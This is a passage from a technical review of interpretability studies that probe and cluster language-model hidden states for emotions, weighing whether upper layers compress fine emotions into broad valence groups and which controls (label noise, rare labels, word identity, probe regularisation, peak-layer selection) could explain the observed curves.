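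The study also lacks the closest pairs, such as fear and nervousness or grief and sadness, because nervousness, grief, remorse, embarrassment, pride and relief fell below the threshold of 100 correctly labeled comments. For nervousness, Gemma correctly labeled only 37 comments and Mistral 35. The closest remaining pairs include anger and annoyance, and joy and excitement. The estimates for some other pairs are imprecise. Gemma correctly labeled 101 realization comments, which leaves about 40 test comments in any pair that includes realization, and a standard error of about five percentage points when accuracy is 90%.

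Keeping only correct answers removes much of the evidence that compression would leave. If a model blurs nervousness into fear and answers "fear" for a nervous comment, that comment is excluded. This filter excluded more than 80% of the comments for Gemma and Mistral. Choi and Weber also found that misclassified comments lie closer to the boundary between the two emotions involved. The maps therefore show how the models arrange comments whose emotion they can name, which are probably the more obvious ones.

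This selection guaranteed high accuracy in the last layer for Tak and colleagues, who probed the position that produces the answer. It does not do so here, because an average over all tokens can lose separability even if the emotions remain perfectly separable at the final position. The late dip could therefore reflect a change at the positions of the comment's own words. The average also includes the list of labels, which comes before the comment in the prompt. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the list's hidden states contain no information about the comment. They make up a larger part of the average when the comment is short, so a probe could use comment length as a clue.

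### Can valence alone produce the V?

A two-dimensional map can fit ratings of valence and arousal well without showing that the model represents both, because the fit is a joint score and valence can account for most of it. If the valence ratings had four times the variance of the arousal ratings, a map that reproduced valence exactly and contained no information about arousal would have an R² of 0.8. Choi and Weber also calculated separate correlations for the two ratings after the rotation, but their counts of aligned layers come from the joint score.

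The V shape may also come partly from using accuracy as a distance. In a model where emotions differ only in valence, with neutral halfway between sadness and joy, a probe might separate neutral from each of the other two 95% of the time, and sadness from joy 100% of the time. If the three emotions lay on a straight line, the distance from sadness to joy would be 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.9. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so they form a triangle instead, with neutral well away from the line between sadness and joy. When accuracies range from 50% to 100%, three emotions can lie on a straight line only if two of the accuracies are 50% and the third is 100%. A single valence scale will therefore look bent on such a map, with neutral at the bend. Human ratings put neutral at the low-arousal point of a similar V, so the two maps could agree even if the model had no information about arousal beyond the strength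 of valence.

One of the study's own results fits this reading. Choi and Weber compared classical scaling with Isomap, which measures distance along a chain of neighbouring points and so can straighten a curve. They scored each map by trustworthiness, which is 1 when the neighbours on the map are also neighbours in the original distances. With only one dimension, Isomap raised the median score by 0.161 in Gemma and 0.127 in Mistral. With more dimensions, the two methods differed by less than 0.03. Much of the V can therefore be straightened into one line from negative through neutral to positive, and an independent arousal dimension would not fit on that line.

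Choi and Weber also tested the alignment without probes. They replaced accuracy with the angle between the average hidden states for two emotions, a measure that does not reach a ceiling when a probe makes no errors. They found significant alignment broadly across the layers, so the resemblance to human ratings is not just an effect of the probes. It could still come from valence. Isolating arousal would require examining pairs such as fear and sadness, which both passed the threshold in both models.

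The map also leaves out most of the differences among the emotions. Choi and Weber's figure of about 17 effective dimensions for Gemma is a participation ratio, 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of the variation along direction i. For 20 emotions the maximum is 19, which occurs when every pair is equally far apart. The figure is high partly because accuracies average more than 90%, which leaves little room for some pairs to be much further apart than others. But with a ratio of 17, the map's two dimensions can contain at most 21% of the variation. The agreement with human ratings concerns the variation within the map, and the variation outside it includes noise and whatever else distinguishes specific emotions.

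### The groups that clustering finds

Iyer and colleagues clustered the hidden states of seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using only comments with a single label. They took the hidden state at the final position of the emotion prompt, which had matched the labels best in their pilot comparison, and rescaled every hidden state to the same length.

They mainly used k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters, k. It picks k starting centres, assigns every comment to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its comments, and repeats these last two steps until the assignments stop changing. K-means always returns k clusters, even if the data have no such groups, so the result needs a measure of quality.

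One such measure is the silhouette. For a single comment, let a be its average distance to the other comments in its cluster and b its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. Then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A comment at an average distance of 6 from its own cluster and 8 from the nearest other cluster has a silhouette of 0.25. Values near 1 mean compact, well-separated clusters, and values near 0 mean overlapping ones. The silhouette doesn't use the emotion labels.

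Adjusted mutual information (AMI) compares the clusters C with the labels Y:

AMI = (I(C;Y) − E) / (½[H(C) + H(Y)] − E)

I is the mutual information between clusters and labels, H is entropy (how evenly the comments are spread over the clusters or labels), and E is the average mutual information between random clusters of the same sizes and the labels. Without the correction for E, using more clusters would raise the score by chance.

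Iyer and colleagues first found the layer of each model at which 28 clusters agreed best with the 28 labels. At that layer they tried every k from 2 to 35, and they also trained probes there. For each set of labels, they recorded how many clusters were needed to reach 95% of the highest AMI:

| Model | Match between two clusters and valence | Clusters needed: 28 labels | 7 families | 4 sentiment classes | Probe macro F1: 28 labels | 7 families | 4 sentiment classes |
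|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | .798 | 17 | 3 | 2 | .376 | .540 | .632 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | .783 | 13 | 4 | 3 | .404 | .556 | .638 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .799 | 15 | 4 | 4 | .378 | .524 | .642 |
| Gemma-2-2B | .812 | 14 | 4 | 2 | .368 | .520 | .629 |
| Gemma-2-9B | .802 | 15 | 6 | 2 | .360 | .524 | .625 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | .837 | 13 | 3 | 3 | .365 | .514 | .623 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .820 | 15 | 6 | 3 | .401 | .547 | .654 |

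The silhouette was highest with two clusters in all seven models. Balanced accuracy measures how well these clusters match valence. It averages the share of positive comments in one cluster and the share of negative comments in the other, so a random division would score .5. Averaged over the positive and negative groups, between 16% and 22% of comments fell in the wrong cluster. The score leaves out neutral and ambiguous comments, which did not follow the division neatly. Runs with different random starting points agreed almost perfectly in Gemma-2-2B (.992 on an index where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means chance agreement), but less well in Llama-3.2-3B (.685).

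These results are good evidence that valence is the most prominent emotional difference in the hidden states. They do not show whether arousal forms a second broad group, because the released sentiment classes group emotions only by valence.

The four sentiment classes need fewer clusters than the 28 emotion labels, which is evidence that the emotions are also grouped by sentiment. If they formed 28 equally distant clusters, an algorithm restricted to two or four clusters would combine emotions without regard to sentiment, and it would need many more clusters to recover the sentiment classes.

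The 13 to 17 clusters for the 28 labels do not mean that a model merges half of the emotions, because some labels are so rare that they barely affect the score. Grief, pride, nervousness and relief together account for 263 comments, or 0.7% of the data. AMI would barely fall if k-means put these four into other emotions' clusters, even if the model represented them perfectly.

### Which emotions share clusters

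To see which emotions overlap, Iyer and colleagues divided the comments into 28 clusters and calculated how often two comments land in the same one:

| Two comments with | Chance of sharing a cluster |
|---|---|
| the same label | 14.0% to 17.6% |
| different labels from the same family | 5.0% to 6.0% |
| labels from different families | 2.7% to 3.1% |

Within each model, different labels from the same family shared clusters 1.7 to 2.2 times as often as labels from different families. Iyer and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning the labels to families of the same sizes 10,000 times, and no reassignment produced as large a gap in any model. Of the 378 pairs of labels, fear and nervousness ranked in the top three for overlap in every model, embarrassment and remorse in the top seven, and grief and sadness in the top eleven. Anger and disgust also overlapped more than average in every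 model, although they belong to different families.

The third part of the compression claim predicts that confusions stay within broad groups, and these overlaps mostly do. But valence may again explain much of the family effect. Of the 86 pairs within a family, 66 are pairs of positive emotions, because all twelve positive emotions are in the joy family. Of the 292 pairs from different families, 251 are also from different sentiment classes. Clusters that reflected only positive and negative sentiment would therefore produce a family effect too. A sharper test would use only negative emotions and compare the 14 pairs within a family, such as fear and nervousness, with the 41 pairs from different families, such as fear and sadness.

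When Iyer and colleagues weighted each family equally, so that the joy family no longer dominated, the gap roughly doubled or more in every model. This suggests that the small negative families are tighter than the joy family. But equal weighting counts the fear family as much as any other, even though it has only one pair of labels, and one of those is nervousness, a rare label on which raters often disagreed.

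The first row of the table is evidence against a complete merger of specific emotions into families. Comments with the same specific label shared a cluster more than twice as often as comments with different labels from the same family. If nervousness had merged into fear, remorse into sadness and so on, the two rates would be equal.

#### A weaker result with another algorithm

The family effect was stable when Iyer and colleagues changed the number of clusters, the layer or the starting point of k-means. These variants also ranked pairs similarly to the main analysis, with median correlations of .86 to .91. The effect was much less stable when they switched to agglomerative clustering, which starts with every comment as its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters whose members are closest on average. Depending on the model, same-family labels overlapped more than others in 35%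 to 93% of settings, and significantly more in 10% to 80%. Median correlations with the original ranking of pairs fell to between .03 and .69.

Iyer and colleagues note that this check changed the measure of distance as well as the algorithm, from straight-line distance to the angle between hidden states. The new measure probably matters little, because both measures rank the comments' neighbours identically when the vectors have equal length. The data are a more likely cause, because this check used at most 100 comments per label, whereas the neutral label alone had 12,823 in the main analysis. The algorithms also behave differently. K-means tends to cut a continuous cloud of points into parts of similar extent, while agglomerative clustering can leave one large cluster and a few outliers. If the emotions blend without gaps, the two methods should disagree.

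This makes the list of overlapping pairs uncertain, but some evidence for the families doesn't depend on clusters. The average hidden states for labels in the same family pointed in more similar directions than those for labels in different families. The difference was significant in all seven models, though less clearly in Gemma-2-2B (p = .0115) than in the others (p ≤ .001).

### Why dominance is not late loss

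Iyer and colleagues found that clusters matched the 28 labels increasingly well until late in the network. The match, measured by AMI, peaked between .76 and .94 of the way through, depending on the model, with peak values from .171 to .213. A loss of fine detail should weaken this match, so in a model with 32 layers, any loss would be limited to the last two to eight layers.

The late peak also conflicts with the results from pairwise probes. Both studies include Gemma-2-9B, although Iyer and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version. Average separability in Choi and Weber's study peaked at depth 0.48 and then declined, whereas Iyer and colleagues' clusters matched the fine labels best at depth 0.76 or later. The studies also differ in whether they average over tokens or take the final position, whether they discard wrong answers, and whether they use probes or clusters, and any of these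 differences could move the peak. A claim that this model loses fine distinctions after its middle layers would therefore have to specify how those distinctions were measured, because at the position just before the model answers, the clusters match the fine labels more closely for at least another quarter of the network.

However, AMI measures information only indirectly. It can rise because emotions move apart or because differences unrelated to emotion shrink, leaving emotion as the main difference that k-means detects. For the same reason, clear positive and negative clusters do not imply that finer distinctions have faded. Suppose that between two layers the distance between positive and negative comments grows from 4 to 8 units, while fear and nervousness stay 1 unit apart and the scatter within each emotion stays at 1. The two-way split becomes much more prominent, but d′ for fear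 and nervousness is 1 at both layers.

The probes confirm that fine distinctions are still present at the layer of best agreement. They did better on coarse labels, but not unusually so. Macro F1 was between .23 and .27 higher with four classes than with 28 labels, about the same as the .23 gain in the BERT baseline by Demszky and colleagues.

These scores come from one layer per model, so they cannot show that detail is lost in the upper layers. A macro F1 of .38 near the top would suggest lost detail if the middle layers had scored .45, but added detail if they had scored .30. Iyer and colleagues also chose the layer by how well its clusters matched the 28 labels, which favours layers where fine distinctions are prominent.

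The dimensionality of the label averages supports the same conclusion as the probes. Their effective rank is 8 to 12, far more than valence and arousal would need, though it may be somewhat inflated. The average for grief, for example, comes from so few comments that it still contains much of their individual variation, which adds differences in arbitrary directions. Iyer and colleagues do not claim that information disappears in the upper layers.

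### Fine and coarse curves in one model

As of December 2026, no published study appears to plot comparable probe curves for fine and coarse emotion groupings across all layers of one model, on texts chosen without regard to the model's answers. Several come close. Di Palma and colleagues measured both sentiment and six emotions in every layer of three Llama models, but used different datasets for the two. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) looked for emotional information in the layers of a model that accepts images, but used photographs of natural scenes and a few broad emotions instead of closely related ones.

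Bollepally and colleagues report a full layer-by-layer curve for ten emotions, which declines toward the top layers, but no curve for coarse groups. They could add one for valence without training new probes by counting how often the predicted emotion has the right valence. Because eight of the emotions are negative and only two are positive, random guesses would get the valence right 68% of the time, so a high score would be weaker evidence than it seems.

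At the best layer, their probe's weight vectors for afraid and terrified had a cosine similarity of 0.446, and those for angry and furious 0.411. For afraid and anxious it was only 0.079, although both emotions are unpleasant and high in arousal. The weights of a regularised probe sum to zero over the labels, which pushes the average similarity among ten labels to about −0.11. Afraid and anxious are therefore still more alike than a typical pair, but much less alike than afraid and terrified. Similarity at that layer tracks whether two words are near-synonyms more closely than whether they share a quadrant of valence and arousal.

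The closest existing test of the claim is by Tak and colleagues, who probed Llama-3.2-1B for 13 emotions and for the writers' own ratings of each event on scales such as pleasantness, suddenness and who was responsible. At every layer, they fitted a linear regression to predict each rating from the last token's hidden state. The fit levelled off after about layer 10 of 16, as did the accuracy for emotions. A small neural network trained on the emotions did much better than the linear probe in the early layers but also peaked around layer 10. Fine and coarse information thus levelled off at about the same layer, with no sign that one faded while the other remained.

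This is weak evidence against compression, because using only correctly labeled texts keeps the emotions separable in the last layer. Tak and colleagues also scored emotions by accuracy and pleasantness by R², the share of variance explained, so a drop in one score has no obvious equivalent in the other. None of the ratings directly measures arousal.

Tak and colleagues also compared the direction that the probe uses for each emotion with the direction that predicts pleasantness. In the early layers, joy and pride pointed toward pleasantness and emotions such as sadness pointed away from it, as expected. This relation weakened from about layer 10, and by the last layer the emotion directions were nearly at right angles to the pleasantness direction. If the upper layers reduced emotions to their valence, the emotion directions should instead have become more closely tied to pleasantness.

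Tak and colleagues conclude that the concepts decouple as the network specialises, but the angles between probe directions could have another explanation. In a hidden state with 2,048 numbers, many sets of weights can predict the same label. For texts the model answers correctly, the last hidden state also contains a strong signal for the next word, and an emotion probe can rely on that signal instead of valence even if valence is still present. Comparing where joyful and sad texts fall along the pleasantness direction at each layer would show whether valence had weakened.

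## Could the labels, the texts or the classifier produce the pattern?

If the upper layers compress specific emotions into broad groups, probe accuracy for specific emotions should fall near the top of the model while accuracy for the broad groups stays level. Flaws in the data or the probe can produce the same pattern. Raters disagree about similar emotions, some emotions are rare, and a single word can reveal the label. A probe can also memorise labels, or respond to the scale of the hidden states instead of their content.

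### Disagreement among raters

Demszky and colleagues measured agreement on the GoEmotions labels in two ways. Interrater correlation compares each rater's judgments with the average judgment of the other raters. Cohen's kappa compares two randomly chosen ratings of each comment and corrects for chance, so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Their fine-tuned BERT model tended to do best on the emotions that raters agreed about:

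| Emotion | Interrater correlation | Cohen's kappa | BERT's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gratitude | 0.645 | 0.749 | 0.86 |
| love | 0.446 | 0.555 | 0.78 |
| sadness | 0.346 | 0.336 | 0.49 |
| fear | 0.266 | 0.394 | 0.60 |
| annoyance | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.34 |
| nervousness | 0.164 | 0.144 | 0.35 |
| grief | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.00 |

GoEmotions raters saw each comment without its author, forum or the rest of the conversation. *Emo Pillars* (2025), a paper on emotion classifiers, cites an analysis by Yang and colleagues showing that more labels fit a comment when this context is missing.

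The raters' judgments also overlap for the emotions that models merge. Comments that raters marked as nervous also tended to be marked as fearful, and BERT confused nervousness with fear, grief with sadness and pride with admiration. Fear and nervousness share clusters in all seven models that Iyer and colleagues studied, but this may reflect the labels more than the models, because a model that predicted the raters' choices perfectly would also mix the two emotions. Iyer and colleagues accept this point and describe their result as a mismatch with the dataset's categories, not with human psychology.

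Raters can still tell the fine-grained emotions apart to some extent. Demszky and colleagues split the ratings of each comment into two random halves, looked for combinations of emotions that varied together across the halves, and checked them against a rater they had left out. All 27 possible dimensions were statistically significant. This doesn't show that raters distinguish the emotions well, because with tens of thousands of comments even a weak distinction reaches significance.

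Label noise limits accuracy at every layer. Suppose a probe separates fear from nervousness with true accuracy a, and a share ε of the test labels is wrong at random. The measured accuracy is then

(1 − ε)a + ε(1 − a) = ε + (1 − 2ε)a

Random label errors can explain low accuracy on specific emotions, but not a fall in accuracy across layers, because such errors leave a flat curve flat. They also make a real fall look smaller. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, a true fall from 84% to 69% appears as a fall from about 70% to 61%.

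Labelling errors that depend on a text's wording are a bigger problem. In GoEmotions, "sorry" is the word most strongly associated with remorse, and it is also typical of sadness. If raters sometimes chose remorse because they saw "sorry", even when the writer was offering condolences, the label would partly reflect the word. Accuracy would then drop when the word became harder to read from the hidden states, even if the emotion did not.

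One test is to recompute the curve using only the 17,763 comments (31% of the dataset) for which at least three raters agreed on a label. If compression causes the fall, the fall should be at least as large on these comments, because less label noise hides it. Few of them are likely to express nervousness or grief, so the test would work better for pairs of common emotions, such as anger and annoyance.

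### Rare and mixed emotions

Iyer and colleagues had 12,823 comments labeled neutral and 39 labeled grief, a ratio of about 330 to 1. An imbalance like this can turn a small loss of separation into a large loss of accuracy on rare labels, but it doesn't make a curve fall by itself.

Take two labels whose values follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier example, and let one label be r times as common as the other. A probe makes the fewest errors if it moves its cut-off toward the rare label. It then recognises this share of the rare label's texts:

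Φ(d′/2 − ln(r)/d′)

The effect of halving d′ depends heavily on r:

| | d′ = 2 | d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels equally common | 84% | 69% |
| One label ten times as common | 44% | 4% |

With a ratio of ten to one, the probe almost never predicts the rare label, so macro F1 would fall sharply. The score of a coarse probe for two large, well-separated groups would hardly change, even if its d′ had also halved. The additional errors would also tend to stay in the right coarse group, because the probe replaces a rare emotion with a similar, more common one. Imbalance can therefore make a uniform drop in d′ satisfy all three parts of the compression claim.

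Using equal numbers of texts per label controls for label imbalance. Bollepally and colleagues did this, as did Zhang and Zhong, and both teams still found lower accuracy in the top layers than at the peak, so imbalance cannot fully explain such falls.

Iyer and colleagues kept only comments with a single emotion label, which removed 16% of the 43,410 in the training set. The excluded comments include any that raters labeled as both fear and nervousness, or both joy and excitement. These texts are closest to the boundary between similar emotions, where a slight shift in the hidden state would change the probe's prediction. Leaving them out probably raises accuracy at every layer and makes a late fall harder to detect. A probe that makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each emotion could include them.

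### Words, topics and text length

Some GoEmotions labels can almost be predicted from a single word. Demszky and colleagues measured, in standard deviations, how strongly each word is associated with each emotion. "Thanks" scores 75 for gratitude and "lol" 66 for amusement, while "scared" scores 16 for fear and "nervous" 8 for nervousness. For grief, only "died" and "rip" passed their threshold of 3.

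A bag-of-words baseline measures how well such words predict the emotion without a language model. It counts how often each word occurs in a text, ignoring word order, and usually gives less weight to words that occur in many texts (a scheme called TF-IDF). A logistic regression then predicts the emotion from these counts. Bollepally and colleagues' baseline came within nine points of the probe on their best layer, so vocabulary alone was enough to achieve most of the probe's performance.

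The words in a text also reveal its topic. In Bollepally and colleagues' data, one description labeled "terrified" is about a tornado, and one labeled "devastated" is about a mother's death. A probe could classify both correctly by detecting disasters and bereavements, without any information about emotion. To separate topic from emotion, Keeman wrote scenes for each emotion in three topic areas. The grief scenes are about bereavement, the end of a career or the end of a relationship. If the hidden states encoded topic, those for bereavement scenes should be similar whatever emotion the scenes convey. A stricter test would be to train the probe on two topics and evaluate it on the third.

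Shou and Guan use pairs of nearly identical stories to hold the topic constant. They also built placebo pairs that differ only in whether the events happen on a Tuesday or a Thursday. The weekday should have no bearing on jealousy, so any apparent effect would mean the method is flawed.

A text's length and origin can also help identify its label. In Zhang and Zhong's dataset, the median surprise text has 12 words and the median sadness text has 27. A language model rewrote or generated 77% of the fear texts but only 18% of the neutral ones. A classifier that could detect only machine-written text could label it "fear" and everything else "neutral". On a balanced test set with the same mix of sources, it would be right about 23% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

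These cues are in the text regardless of the layer, so they mainly raise the whole curve. They make it fall only if the hidden states in the upper layers carry less information about them, and there is evidence that this happens for words.

### Fading word identity

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how similar a word's hidden states are across different sentences in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its word vectors. After subtracting the similarity of randomly chosen words, Ethayarajh found that a word's hidden states generally became less alike toward the top of all three models. In GPT-2's last layer, they depended almost entirely on context.

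A probe can lose accuracy for this reason alone. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, demonstrated this with parts of speech, such as noun and verb. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, then trained a second probe to predict these random tags. Since the tags have no linguistic meaning, the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between accuracy on the real task and on this control task is the probe's selectivity. For linear probes on ELMo, the results were:

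| ELMo layer | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

From layer 1 to layer 2, the probe's accuracy at tagging parts of speech fell slightly, while its ability to recognise individual words fell by six points, ten times as much. Hewitt and Liang suggest that tagging accuracy fell because layer 2 holds less information about word identity, not because it encodes parts of speech less well, as accuracy alone would imply.

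Emotion probes face the same ambiguity, which probably affects fine labels more than coarse ones. Whether a comment expresses fear or nervousness may depend on one word, "scared" or "nervous", while the rest of the comment shows that the feeling is unpleasant. As that word becomes harder to recover, a probe would confuse the two emotions but still get the valence right. This would match all three parts of the compression claim, but calling it compression of emotion would be misleading if the model also represented the difference between fear and nervousness in some other way.

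A bag-of-words score is the same at every layer, so subtracting it lowers the accuracy curve without changing its shape. Researchers instead need a measure of word identity for each layer, such as a probe that predicts which emotion word a text contains. If the probe's accuracy falls over the same layers as fine emotion accuracy, the loss of word information is a likely cause. Alternatively, they can plot the curve for texts without emotion words, such as Keeman's scenes, where a late fall could not come from the loss of such words.

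### Memorisation and probe capacity

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks mainly to compare probes. On ELMo's first layer, a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units predicted parts of speech about as well as a linear probe (97.3% against 97.2%), but it also predicted 92.8% of the random tags. Its selectivity, the difference between its two accuracies, was only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and left part-of-speech accuracy at 97.2%. Dropout, which limits overfitting by switching off random units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

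The control task does not carry over directly to whole texts, because a probe can memorise the tag of a recurring word, but a comment normally appears only once. If researchers shuffle the emotion labels among comments, no probe can predict them for new comments. Bollepally and colleagues ran this check and obtained 10.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies models trained on small artificial tasks, likewise reports that probes for shuffled labels stayed at baseline in every layer. Such results help to rule out leaks between training and test data, for example through duplicate texts, but they don't show how much a probe relies on individual words.

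A random-label control is informative only if it attaches the labels to something that recurs. In research on reasoning, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning is useful when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning are useful more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control assigns a random label to each position, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. In the layers the paper focuses on, all 50 probes beat the second control.

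An emotion study could do the same by giving each emotion word a random label and assigning that label to every text containing the word. It could also shuffle the real labels among texts that share an emotion word. If a probe trained on the real labels had a smaller advantage over one trained on the shuffled labels in the upper layers, the model would be losing information about emotion beyond the word itself.

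*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises control tasks. It replaces the separate classifier with a learned prompt, and this method predicted 74.5% of random word tags correctly, although other tests suggested that it learned very little on its own. High accuracy on a control task may therefore come partly from the hidden states, which make words easy to identify, and not only from a probe that memorises too well. This objection matters less for comparisons between layers, because they need to measure how easily words can be identified at each layer.

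A linear probe can also have too little capacity to detect distinctions that a layer stores in nonlinear form. Tak and colleagues trained a small network whose performance levelled off at about the same depth as their linear probe's, which counts against this explanation in the model they tested. But this result isn't conclusive, because a network can also miss distinctions if it is poorly trained. In some comparisons in *Refit the Probe*, the network scored lower than the linear probe, for example 52.5% against 56.0%. The network can represent every boundary that a linear probe can, so the shortfall must come from training.

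### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, transmitting that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong.

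The total must also cover the cost of describing the probe. One way to include it is the online code, which sends the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label for K labels (4.8 bits for the 28 GoEmotions labels). Sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

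L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the labels in the next block. The code is short if a probe can learn the task from few examples.

Voita and Titov tested this on the word vectors below ELMo's first layer. A probe predicted random word tags more accurately than real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%), so accuracy was misleading. The online code was much longer for the random tags, at 302,000 bits against 173,000. Description length also ranked the layers more reliably. With one random seed, accuracy was higher for layer 1 than for layer 2 (97.48% against 97.31%), and with another it was higher for layer 2 (97.48% against 97.38%). The code was clearly shorter for layer 1 with every seed. This stability would be useful because the drops in emotion accuracy in the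 upper layers are often only a point or two.

Description length has a further advantage for the compression claim, because the cost of a fine label splits exactly into two parts:

−log₂ p(emotion) = −log₂ p(group) − log₂ p(emotion | group)

Suppose a probe gives a comment labelled "nervousness" a probability of 0.8 for the negative group and a quarter of that, 0.2, for nervousness itself. Encoding the label then takes 2.32 bits: 0.32 for the group and 2 for the emotion within it. If the upper layers compress emotions into groups, the bits for the emotion within the group should rise there while the bits for the group stay level. A general loss of readability would raise both. Both numbers come from the same probe and share a unit, unlike the accuracies of separately trained fine and coarse probes. The bits for the group can still approach zero when the probe has plenty of training data,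 but the early blocks of an online code, where data are scarce, leave more room for differences between layers.

No emotion study discussed here reports description lengths by layer. The closest is Bollepally and colleagues' learning curve for layer 11, where held-out accuracy rose from 58.7% with 80 training examples per emotion to 63.6% with 320. Similar curves for the last few layers would show whether emotions take more examples to learn there.

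### Scale and anisotropy

Hidden states in the upper layers can differ in scale and shape from those below, so a probe with the same settings at every layer may classify them less accurately. Ethayarajh found that hidden states occupy a narrow cone instead of pointing evenly in all directions (anisotropy). In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of two random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in layer 12, the last. A few dimensions with very large values in every hidden state are enough to produce such a cone.

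Raw cosine similarity is a poor measure of whether emotions have merged. Bollepally and colleagues found that the average hidden states for their ten emotions had similarities above 0.99 in every layer, although probes could tell most of the emotions apart.

Anisotropy need not make a probe less accurate, because adding the same vector to every hidden state leaves the differences between texts unchanged, and the probe's constants can absorb the shift. It can lower accuracy if researchers rescale all hidden states to length 1 and use the same regularisation strength λ at every layer. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c are √(2(1 − c)) apart, so a rise in similarity from 0.6 to 0.99 shrinks the typical distance from 0.89 to 0.14. If the differences between emotions shrink in proportion, the probe needs weights about six times as large to make the same predictions, which makes the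 penalty 40 times as large. The probe loses fine distinctions first because they depend on the smallest differences and so need the largest weights. The fine curve would therefore fall while the coarse curve did not, even though rescaling had removed almost no information.

Without rescaling, a fixed λ instead becomes too weak in the upper layers and the probe overfits, because hidden-state norms usually grow with depth, as they do in Gemma-2-27B. Overfitting also hurts fine labels most, since they have the fewest examples.

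The two remedies, standardising the features and choosing the penalty λ separately for each layer, work best together. Within each layer, standardisation subtracts each dimension's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that a few large dimensions no longer dominate. Researchers should compute both numbers from the training texts alone, to keep information about the test texts out of the probe. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, standardised their features this way and tuned λ on validation texts, but for only one layer in each of two models. Bollepally and colleagues chose among nine values of λ, from 0.0001 to 10,000, at every layer. Their curve still declined toward the top, so a fixed penalty cannot explain the decline.

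### Choosing the peak layer

Picking the highest of many noisy scores creates an apparent decline from that peak, which is usually larger for fine labels than for coarse ones. In a 32-layer model with a true accuracy of 65% on fine labels and 95% on coarse labels at every layer, 800 test texts would give standard errors of 1.7 and 0.8 points. If errors were independent across layers, fine accuracy would appear to fall from its peak by 3.5 points on average, and coarse accuracy by 1.6. Testing every layer on the same texts reduces both figures, but fine accuracy would still appear to fall further.

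Bollepally and colleagues checked their best layer on separate texts, but their evidence for a late decline comes from the same cross-validated scores they used to find the peak. *Emotion2Skill* likewise chooses a layer without using its test set and reports accuracy by layer on validation data. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy peaked at 37.2% at layer 24 and was 33.6% at layer 26. With several thousand comments, a drop of 3.6 points is too large to come only from picking the highest-scoring layer, though a single drop may not be part of a trend.

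Iyer and colleagues note that they did not choose their layer entirely independently of the texts used to test their probes. Khan and colleagues guarded more thoroughly against picking a layer that scored well by chance. They averaged each layer's AUROC with those of its two neighbours, separately on GoEmotions and EmpatheticDialogues, and used the lower average as the layer's score. A study of compression could average neighbouring layers in the same way before locating the peak, then measure the fall from that peak on new texts.

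### Which studies ran which controls

Bollepally and colleagues ran the broadest set of controls on a full layer-by-layer curve, but they did not rule out that the curve declines in the late layers because information about word identity fades there.

| Explanation | Predicted curves | Control | Emotion studies that ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters disagree | fine curve low but level | repeat on texts with strong agreement | none of those discussed here |
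| Some labels are rare | a small uniform loss looks large for fine labels | equal numbers of texts per label | Bollepally and colleagues; Zhang and Zhong; Keeman; Choi and Weber |
| Emotion words fade | fine curve falls, coarse curve holds | texts without emotion words; a word-identity probe at each layer | Keeman and Maheswaran and Desarkar (texts only) |
| Topic or length gives the label away | whole curve too high, possibly with an early peak | matched texts; new topics in the test set | Keeman (several topics per emotion); Shou and Guan (matched pairs) |
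| The probe memorises | high accuracy on random labels for recurring words | control tasks; description length | none; Bollepally and colleagues shuffled labels across texts |
| Information becomes nonlinear | linear curve falls, network's curve holds | both kinds of probe at every layer | Tak and colleagues |
| Hidden states change in scale | fine curve falls if the penalty is fixed | standardise and tune at every layer | Bollepally and colleagues (tuning) |
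| Researchers pick the highest score | apparent fall after the peak, larger for fine labels | choose the peak and measure the fall on different texts | none for the fall; Bollepally and colleagues for the peak |

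## Could the upper layers just be preparing the next word?

Even with clean labels and a well-tuned probe, a late fall in accuracy might not be specific to emotion. A language model uses its last hidden state only to score possible next tokens. If the upper layers reshape the hidden state for that purpose, information the next token does not depend on could become harder to read, whether it is about emotions, dog breeds or sentence length. Zhang and Zhong offered this as a possible reason for the small dip they found in the last layer.

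### How preparing a word could hide an emotion

In the unfinished sentence "My exam is tomorrow and I feel", the next word depends on the exact emotion, because a nervous writer and a terrified one would continue differently. After "nervous", the next token is probably "about" or a full stop, and the exact emotion hardly affects it. A probe at that position might find fear and nervousness less distinct in the upper layers than in the middle ones.

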